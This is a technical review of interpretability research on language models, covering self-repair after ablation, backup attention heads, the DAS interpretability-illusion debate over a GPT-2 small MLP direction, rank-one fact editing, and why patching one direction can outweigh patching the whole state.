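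Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no later component has done anything differently, so this kind of repair looks like a side effect of the edit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in a small model, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

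The second mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If a researcher removes the first component, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7x. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of this effect, though the neurons varied by prompt.

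Some attention heads make up for a loss in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10), which lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. In "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love". On the indirect object task, it suppresses the correct name, but less strongly when the name mover heads are removed. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

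The backup heads, by contrast, raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. They attend to a name less while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation has a single explanation: later components already oppose the upstream signal in the original model, in fixed proportion to it, and ablation merely removes this opposition. Earlier studies couldn't test this because they only compared the model with and without the upstream component. That comparison can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal.

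They therefore changed the signal gradually. Their task was to judge statements as true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the core neuron to a value v and expressed this as a *dose*:

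λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner:

| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
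|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation here more than reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it by half on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal in either case. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the data are balanced, but if a pair's two values are nearly the same, even a small distance between m and the mean produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues saw doses as large as 5.1. The effect of resample ablation depends on the replacement prompt. In a balanced set of true and false statements, about half the replacements change almost nothing and the other half reverse the signal.

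At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron, or a similar direction within a layer's output, contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they swapped in its value from the partner statement and recorded how far the score for the right verdict fell. The results roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

E is the direction's contribution, *own* is the part of it that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the direction is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, it is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, measured on true statements, *own* is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. In the original model, the neuron contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.33, and at −1 it contributes +0.40.

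### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Slope size also correlated with how well each direction's input weights lined up with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation.

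They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, weighted by measurement precision. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line usually stops fitting.

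As an independent test, Ahmad and colleagues used the indirect object task, with two name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The other six, mostly backup heads, had slopes between −0.13 and −0.02. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response because it received the signal largely through head 10.7, and the curve became nearly straight when they controlled that head as well.

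Their evidence covers one true-or-false task at a single answer position, and one circuit in a small model. They chose the 81 directions because they had readable meanings, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. They acknowledge that a component with almost no coupling in the original model could still switch on under ablation. This would be an exception to their account, and their experiments don't rule it out.

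### What a fixed coefficient settles

If the law holds and an ablation stays within the natural range of doses, later components respond to the missing signal just as they respond to differences between real prompts. The total effect is therefore more informative about the original model than the idea of emergency repair would suggest. In the anti-erasure example, the first component's net contribution is 0.3x. Its direct effect, x, overstates that contribution because the later component always removes most of it.

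However, a fixed coefficient doesn't settle which component produces the output. Suppose an upstream component contributes 1 and a later one follows the law with γ = −0.7. The ablation moves the dose from 1 to 0. Everything then depends on the value of own:

| | Own | Later component, before → after | Output, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-erasure | 0 | −0.7 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Backup | 0.7 | 0 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 |

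In both networks, the later component counteracts the upstream component with the same slope, and ablating the upstream component reduces the output by 0.3. In the first network, the later component was reducing the output all along. In the second, it contributed nothing until the ablation, and the upstream component supplied the entire output. Taking 0.3 as the upstream component's share would therefore be right for the first network but badly wrong for the second.

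The second case also occurs in practice. One of the 52 counterweights, a neuron in Mistral-7B with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, contributes only 0.002 in the original model but 0.095 at a dose of 0. We can fairly say that the core's signal suppresses this neuron, but not that the neuron opposes the verdict. "Fixed opposition" seems a good description of head 10.7 but a rather misleading one of dormant backups, even when both follow the same law.

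Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the effect of weaker suppression from that of dormant backups on the indirect object task. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Copy suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing the name less, changes in other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 may include some MLP layers that were erasing the name before the ablation, so it does not cleanly measure the effect of dormant backups.

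They also measured the effect of removing heads when other heads couldn't compensate. In Pythia-410M, removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.80 logits raised the logit difference by 0.07. When they held the copy suppression heads and the main backups at their original outputs, the same ablation lowered it by 0.73. An ablation study of this model could easily have dismissed heads that contribute substantially to the logit difference. Pythia-12B compensated much less. Removing a direct effect of 0.85 lowered the logit difference by 0.58, or by 1.02 with the responding heads held fixed. A component may therefore look unimportant in a small model and important in a large one even if it contributes the same amount to both.

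Holding later heads fixed is also an edit. It combines a missing signal with later outputs that the model computed when the signal was present. This helps isolate compensation, but it moves the model further from anything it does on a real prompt.

### Searching for backups

Testing heads one at a time in the original model tends to miss backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain this with an interaction term. Corrupting a head in a clean run measures

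effect of restoring the head in a corrupted run + interaction

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is negative for backup name movers because they matter less while the name movers work, and this negative interaction lowers their scores. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium, the rankings of heads by corruption and by restoration had a correlation of only 0.15.

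Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the original model, with the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when ablated alone. Their method, CoAx, looks for the difference after removing a known set of components S:

score = effect of ablating the candidate with S removed − effect of ablating it with S present

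The effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions. A backup scores high because it becomes more important once S is gone.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups, which were already partly active, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the original model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx's figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the result wasn't just a response to general damage.

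They then tested whether the heads CoAx found were responsible for the repair. With the name movers removed, they held the top eight heads at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.90. Doing the same to random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

Finally, Gong and colleagues measured *incompleteness*, the gap between the circuit and the full model under the same ablation. Wang and colleagues had introduced this test because a circuit can match the full model's performance while leaving out a redundant path that matters only after damage. Even with the backups included, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference. Gong and colleagues tested only the removal of the name movers, which produced a gap of 0.47 for the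 circuit without backups, 0.30 with the known backups, and 0.24 with the eight heads from CoAx.

A lower incompleteness score doesn't by itself show that a method has found the right heads. Choosing heads by their effect after the name movers were removed reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, yet holding those heads at their original outputs caused a drop of only 0.03. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, CoAx scores correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads CoAx selected completed circuits better than random heads did, though in three of those models, adding the next-strongest heads of the same type worked at least as well.

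## One direction in GPT-2 small and the dispute over what it shows

Compensation can make an important component look unimportant, whereas patching a learned direction can produce a large effect in a component that contributes almost nothing. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described such a case. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small that appeared to carry the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer does little for the indirect object task. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. A group that includes the developers of DAS replied that it was not an illusion.

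### The position signal

Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce the signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The signal is mostly about the name's position. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", it amounts to "avoid the second name". The name movers, in layers 9 to 11, read it from the residual stream at the last token.

If the sentence begins "Then, John and Mary" instead, the right answer is still "Mary", but the signal is now "avoid the first name". A researcher can therefore look for the signal by patching between the two sentences. If the patch transfers the signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong position, and the model should answer "John".

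Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction with this effect in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both locations lie between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places.

### How a patch can activate an unused direction

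A patch along a direction v changes the output only if the two runs differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses any direction with both properties. However, v can get them from two unrelated directions:

- A *disconnected* direction d varies with the input, but no later component reads it.
- A *dormant* direction r would change the output if it varied, but it has the same value in both runs.

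Suppose that d and r are perpendicular and have length 1, and that v = (d + r)/√2. Let Δ be the source state minus the original state h. Since Δ·r = 0, the two runs differ along v by

Δ·v = (Δ·d)/√2

The patch adds this amount of v, which gives the new state

h + (Δ·v)v = h + ½(Δ·d)d + ½(Δ·d)r

The later layers ignore the change along d but respond to the change along r, which did not vary before. Patching along d alone would not have affected the output, while patching along r alone would have left the state unchanged. If v is at an angle α to d, the change along r is sin α cos α times Δ·d, which is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes d and r equally.

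Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden numbers and simply copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ passes the input on. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Direction patched | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
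| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5, but h₃ is still 1. The extra 4 comes from h₂, which is zero on every real input.

### What the learned direction did

The MLP layer expands its input of 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix W then converts these back to 768 numbers. W therefore has a *null space* of at least 2,304 dimensions, within which changes to the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Researchers can check for the illusion by removing the part of the learned direction that lies in the null space and patching along the remainder. If the remainder is dormant, most of the effect should disappear.

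The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference and, in brackets, the percentage of patches that made the model choose the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one, on average, after the patch.

| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0.0) | 123.6% (54.8) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2) | 140.7% (74.8) |
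| Disconnected part removed | 13.5% (0.2) | 127.5% (63.1) |
| Disconnected part only | 0% (0.0) | 13.9% (0.4) |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced the effect to 13.5%, even though this part has no effect by itself. The two parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), as expected if the search had found the strongest mixture of them.

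Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output to the residual stream along the direction the name movers read. This output hardly varied with name position before the patch but varied strongly after it. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP, rather than a single direction, also produced the effect and lowered the logit difference by 62%.

One of their controls used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real layer's. They trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden activations, patched along the direction it found, and added the resulting change in the MLP's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. The random MLP hasn't learned to represent name position, so DAS can evidently find a direction with this effect without relying on anything the layer has learned.

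They expect the same effect in any MLP layer between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The layer's hidden activations usually preserve information about the signal, which provides the disconnected direction, and W can write to every direction in the residual stream, which provides the dormant one. They demonstrated the effect in only two tasks, so their broader expectation is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

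### The direction they accepted

In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part barely mattered. "Disconnected" is only an approximation here, because every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as disconnected if it has no direct effect on where the three main name movers attend. The 13.9% in the table shows that other components make some use of these directions.

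They also had better evidence. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to produce the position signal write to the learned direction. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal there can bypass the patch. With an MLP, the real signal can bypass the layer while the patch creates a second one inside it.

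This is good evidence that the original model uses the residual direction, but it doesn't settle how large the direction's effect is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this direction, too, changes the output more than the complete state that contains it does.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. A method called ROME can make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer:

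W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b determines how strongly the layer responds to a hidden state, and a is what the layer adds to its output in response. Researchers call this a *rank-one* edit. Because it changes the weights, it applies to every prompt. ROME's developers had used a form of patching to find the layers that store a fact before they edited them, but in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

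The three-number network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants it to output 5 when the input is 1. They can change the weight on h₁ from 0 to 4, which gives 4×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 5. The edit works because h₁ varies with the input, even though the original network never used h₁.

A patch along v changes the MLP's output by (Δ·v)Wv, which is also a fixed vector multiplied by an amount that depends on the state. Makelov and colleagues proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit that changes the layer's output in the same way at the patched token. They also approximated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions were very similar to the edits. When they removed the null-space part of these directions, the interventions produced less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

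They then used DAS to change facts directly, with 40 pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The learned directions could switch the model's answer, but only when their null-space part was included. Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can be made to produce a fact, but it doesn't show that the fact was there before. Makelov and colleagues measured only the new answer's probability and the overall size of the change. They did not check whether the edited model updated related facts, so it is unclear how complete these edits are.

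### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main pattern. In their tests, a learned direction transferred name position with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They dispute the interpretation, starting with the three-number network.

Both sides agree that h₃ carries the input there, so h₃ ought to pass the removal test. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising h₃ by 0.8 while lowering h₂ by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one direction that both sides consider faithful.

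They argue that this is to be expected, because the earlier layers determine how a network's states vary, and that variation need not avoid the null space of the later layers. In the small network, every natural state is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which has a component in the null space. A distributed representation that follows the natural variation will usually have one too. They agree that cases like the MLP direction must be common, but consider them a plain fact about the geometry of representations.

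The same network can also have more than one correct description. If h₁ and h₂ are rotated by 45 degrees, the computation becomes

y = x − x + x

Now three routes carry the input, and two of them cancel. The supposedly illusory patch replaces the first x, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, the patch replaces a real copy of the input. Makelov and colleagues had similarly conceded that a different rotation turns their illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They replied that in GPT-2 small, such a change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to do different jobs.

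Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found anything to explain. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small normally answers about 92% of these prompts correctly. They regard this as a failed search that looked successful because it was measured by logit difference. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

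They object that, in the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could pass the test by always producing the source answer, so passing would not show how the model recalls facts.

### How much the reply settles

The objection to the factual experiments is convincing as a point about explanation. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, was added as an author for that version. The objection matters less for the puzzle about editing, since ROME also changes one fact at a time.

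The objection to the metric is weaker. GPT-2 small starts with a logit difference of about 3.3 on these prompts, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a real change, even though the right name usually still gets the higher logit. Accuracy can also miss components that matter. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on individual attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. A score of 4% therefore doesn't establish that the MLP contains nothing relevant.

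The calculation for h₃ has a more basic problem. The remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2) is much shorter than a unit vector, and patching along it without rescaling weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments did rescale, and write that this makes the test even less favourable to h₃, but rescaling makes it more favourable. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the two runs differ along it by 1.79, and the patched output is 1 + 1.79 × 2.24 = 5, so h₃ keeps its full effect.

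The illusory direction does too. This network's output depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1), so after rescaling, every remainder is that same direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

It can do so in a real MLP, where W preserves 768 dimensions. If two runs differ only along v, removing the null-space part and rescaling leaves the MLP's patched output unchanged, however large the removed part is. The test therefore penalises a direction whose variation comes mainly from its null-space part, not every direction that has one. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% indicates that the MLP direction's variation does come mainly from that part. Wu and colleagues are right that null-space parts are normal, but that doesn't explain the drop.

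### Cancellation or dormancy

Makelov and colleagues raise the remaining possibility that the MLP might contain two position signals that cancel each other. Patching the whole MLP would then replace both signals and change little, whereas patching one direction would replace only one and reveal a representation that the model really has.

They consider this unlikely for three reasons. Strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly. The random layer produced the same effect without having learned any signals. And if the argument held for this MLP, it would hold for every MLP between a writer and a reader, although most circuits seem to use few of the model's components. These reasons don't rule out cancellation in one particular layer, and components of language models do partly cancel one another, as in copy suppression and anti-erasure.

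Wu and colleagues write that they would regard well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Tanyel and Ayvaz observe that patching the whole state can't show which of the two readings is correct, because it measures only the net effect that the network itself produces.

Ordinary prompts that change one of the two supposed signals more than the other could settle the dispute. If the MLP really contains both signals, such prompts should exist, and the name movers' attention should shift on them as the patch predicts. If the readable part of the direction never takes its patched values on natural text, the pathway operates only in the edited model, and is latent structure only in the sense that an edit can exploit it. In the three-number network, no such prompt can exist because x fixes all three numbers at once, so the choice between "dormant" and "cancelling"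 is only a choice of description.

### A feature the model doesn't have

The argument about null spaces matters less if an edit can create a feature that the model clearly lacks. To test this, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammar rule in *Parasite Features* under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1b, a small language model, doesn't follow this rule. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with a singular verb.

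They nevertheless learned an edit that made the model behave as if it did. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moved the prediction towards a plural verb. The edit linked a direction that separates the sentences by gender to another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The model may well use both directions, one to choose pronouns and the other to choose verbs, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant. The feature is spurious because the model doesn't connect them. Sutter and colleagues call it a *parasite feature* and treat the MLP direction as a special case of one.

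Their edit was more flexible than standard DAS because it could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation. A rotation can transfer at most half of the variation from one direction to a perpendicular one, as the 45-degree calculation shows, but stretching can amplify the transfer as much as necessary. Rotations alone worked less well in the experiments, but Sutter and colleagues prove that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

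They found the same pattern for a hypothesis that, unlike the gender rule, researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent "carry the one" as a separate variable. If so, patching in this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned edit did this with high accuracy at layer 20. Yet when the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace it used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. The researchers acknowledge that backup components could have hidden some of the damage.

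In their other check, which doesn't rely on removing anything, they moved prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answer changed at each. The prompts with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. To change the answer by 10, the edit had to move a prompt in a perpendicular direction, along which the two groups did not differ. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

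The two directions in GPT-2 small differ in much the same way. The two name orders are already far apart in the residual stream along the direction that the name movers read, but in the MLP's output they are far apart along that direction only after the patch.

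## Copying part of a state that moves the output more than copying all of it

In published results, copying one direction within a state often changes the output more than copying the complete state, the opposite of what one would expect. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used DAS to find a direction for the sentiment of movie reviews in Pythia-1.4b. On their scale, a patch scores 0% if it changes nothing and 100% if it shifts the output as far as switching to a review with the opposite sentiment. Copying only their direction scored 109.8%, while copying the complete state would have scored exactly 100%.

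The gap is larger on *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The paper compared seven ways of finding a direction to patch, and scored each by how far it shifted the log odds between the two continuations. In Pythia-6.9b, DAS averaged 9.95, which multiplies the odds of the new answer by about 21,000. Whole-state patching averaged 4.20, which multiplies them by about 67. At each of nine model sizes, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1.

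Patching the direction that DAS finds can move the output more than patching the whole state that contains it, so a larger effect is not better evidence that the model uses a direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the extra effect comes from how DAS is trained. They also found the sentiment result uncertain. When they reran the code for Pythia-1.4b from three random starting points, the average score was 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The CausalGym result is much more consistent, with DAS scoring higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size.

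### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching copies everything that differs between the two runs at the patched site. It involves no training, so its effect cannot be the product of a search. The effect is therefore a reasonable measure of what the network itself transmits through that site.

The logit difference here is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the original prompt's answer. Let T be the change in this difference when the source prompt replaces the whole original prompt. Whole-state patching produces a change of exactly T at two kinds of site. One is a complete layer, patched at every token position, if the two prompts have the same length. The other is the *readout*, the last layer's output at the last token. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so copying it reproduces the source run's answer.

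Elsewhere, a patch usually covers only one token, and researchers have to measure its effect, G. One example pairs the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with a version that replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated". In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching only one of the two words at layer 2 has about half the effect of patching the entire layer, because later layers still use the other word from the original review.

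### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the original state, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state, which gives its rate of change in each direction. Adding a small enough vector v to the state changes the logit difference by approximately w·v. This is a *first-order* approximation, which treats the later layers as linear.

Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d, with the effect (d·Δ)(w·d). For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ,

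w·Δ = (d₁·Δ)(w·d₁) + … + (dₙ·Δ)(w·dₙ)

The effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore move the output more than the whole does only if the other parts together move it in the opposite direction.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1).

| Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
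| Along Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along w | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
| Along the perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |

The two runs have the same second coordinate, but the patch halfway between Δ and w raises it by 0.354, and the perpendicular patch lowers it by the same amount. The negative effect only undoes the change that the first patch introduced, so it isn't evidence of a separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

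Copying the state along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output more than copying it along any other single direction. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of copying the whole state, which is 1.21 times at 45 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still does. The disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 small has this geometry.

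With many prompt pairs, a single direction d has to work for all of them. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The sum of M's diagonal entries is the average effect of patching the whole state, and M's largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect a single direction can have. Researchers can calculate both before training anything.

Sometimes copying along a single direction cannot move the output more than copying the whole state. Suppose Δ and w both lie along the first axis for one pair and along the second for another. Whole-state patching then has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction can average more than ½ across the two. Something similar happened at the readout on an indirect object task with twenty names, where DAS with one direction had a median effect of only 0.15 to 0.23 T, depending on the model. With 16 directions,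 it exceeded T in every model.

### What the training rewards

The network determines the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction's effect falls. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide objectives into three kinds.

*Effect-seeking* objectives keep rewarding a larger effect. DAS on CausalGym minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability of the source prompt's answer after the patch. If the model gives that answer a probability of 80% on the source prompt, a patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.22, but one that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training favours the exaggerated effect. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

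*Target-aimed* objectives penalise any departure from a chosen effect, for example with the squared difference from T. *Representation-only* objectives, such as linear probes and the difference between the average states of two classes, do not use the patch's effect on the output. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of averages is Δ, so patching along it gives exactly 1.

This explains much of the CausalGym ranking. The six methods other than DAS exceeded whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 published comparisons. Some of them should have scored higher, because the released code read the wrong tokens on 19 of the 29 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code in five models, the score for the difference of averages rose to 96–98% of the score for whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still exceeded whole-state patching on every one.

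### Changing only the objective

To isolate the role of the objective, they trained directions at the readout of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks, starting from the same random directions for each objective. With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and the median effect for each model ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T. With a squared-error objective with T as the target, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

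As expected, training towards T produces an effect close to T. The comparison is still useful because the network, the site and the starting directions were the same, so the difference must come from the objective. But an effect of the right size doesn't show that the direction is right. In the two-coordinate example, patching along Δ and patching along w both give exactly 1, although the two directions are 45 degrees apart.

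The geometry also predicted how large the effects could be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the direction that determines the answer was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum effect of 3.3 T. The maximum predicted from the angle differed from the largest effect found by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This check excluded Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits.

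A second difference between the prompts might have lowered T by pushing the answer the other way. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, for example, the two prompts can differ in their nouns as well as in grammatical number. But DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations when the prompts differed only in number.

Overfitting doesn't explain the excess on similar prompts. On the indirect object task with two names, DAS exceeded T on unfamiliar sentence templates in all 13 models tested. The excess was less robust when the grammar changed. On one such test set, only 97 of 210 combinations had any direction that reliably exceeded T, and the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 T.

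### Effects where the whole state has none

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites inside six small models, where a site is one part of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the sites (90%), by a median of 0.14 T.

Patching a site alone may understate its role if the model also needs information from elsewhere in the sentence. The researchers therefore also measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. G* is the larger of this added effect and the effect of patching the site alone. At 4,300 sites, G* was not significantly above zero but DAS still moved the output towards the source answer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T.

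Discrepancies are larger where the whole state has a small effect. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the verb of the movie review, whole-state patching moved the answer by 0.09 T and DAS moved it by 0.86 T. Much of this excess came from attention.

An attention head scores each earlier token and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights. If a token has 1% of the head's attention, raising its score by 4.6 gives it about 50%. To first order, whole-state patching raises the score only if the two prompts differ along the direction the head uses for scoring. A learned direction can combine the scoring direction with one along which the prompts do differ, so patching along it can attract attention that patching the whole state would not.

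The researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, which reduced the effect of DAS at the verb from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, fixing the weights removed 58% of the excess over G but left 90% of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, it removed 75% of the effect of DAS. Attention therefore seems to provide many of the hidden pathways, though the researchers' formula for a single head predicted where this would happen no better than simple measures such as the size of Δ.

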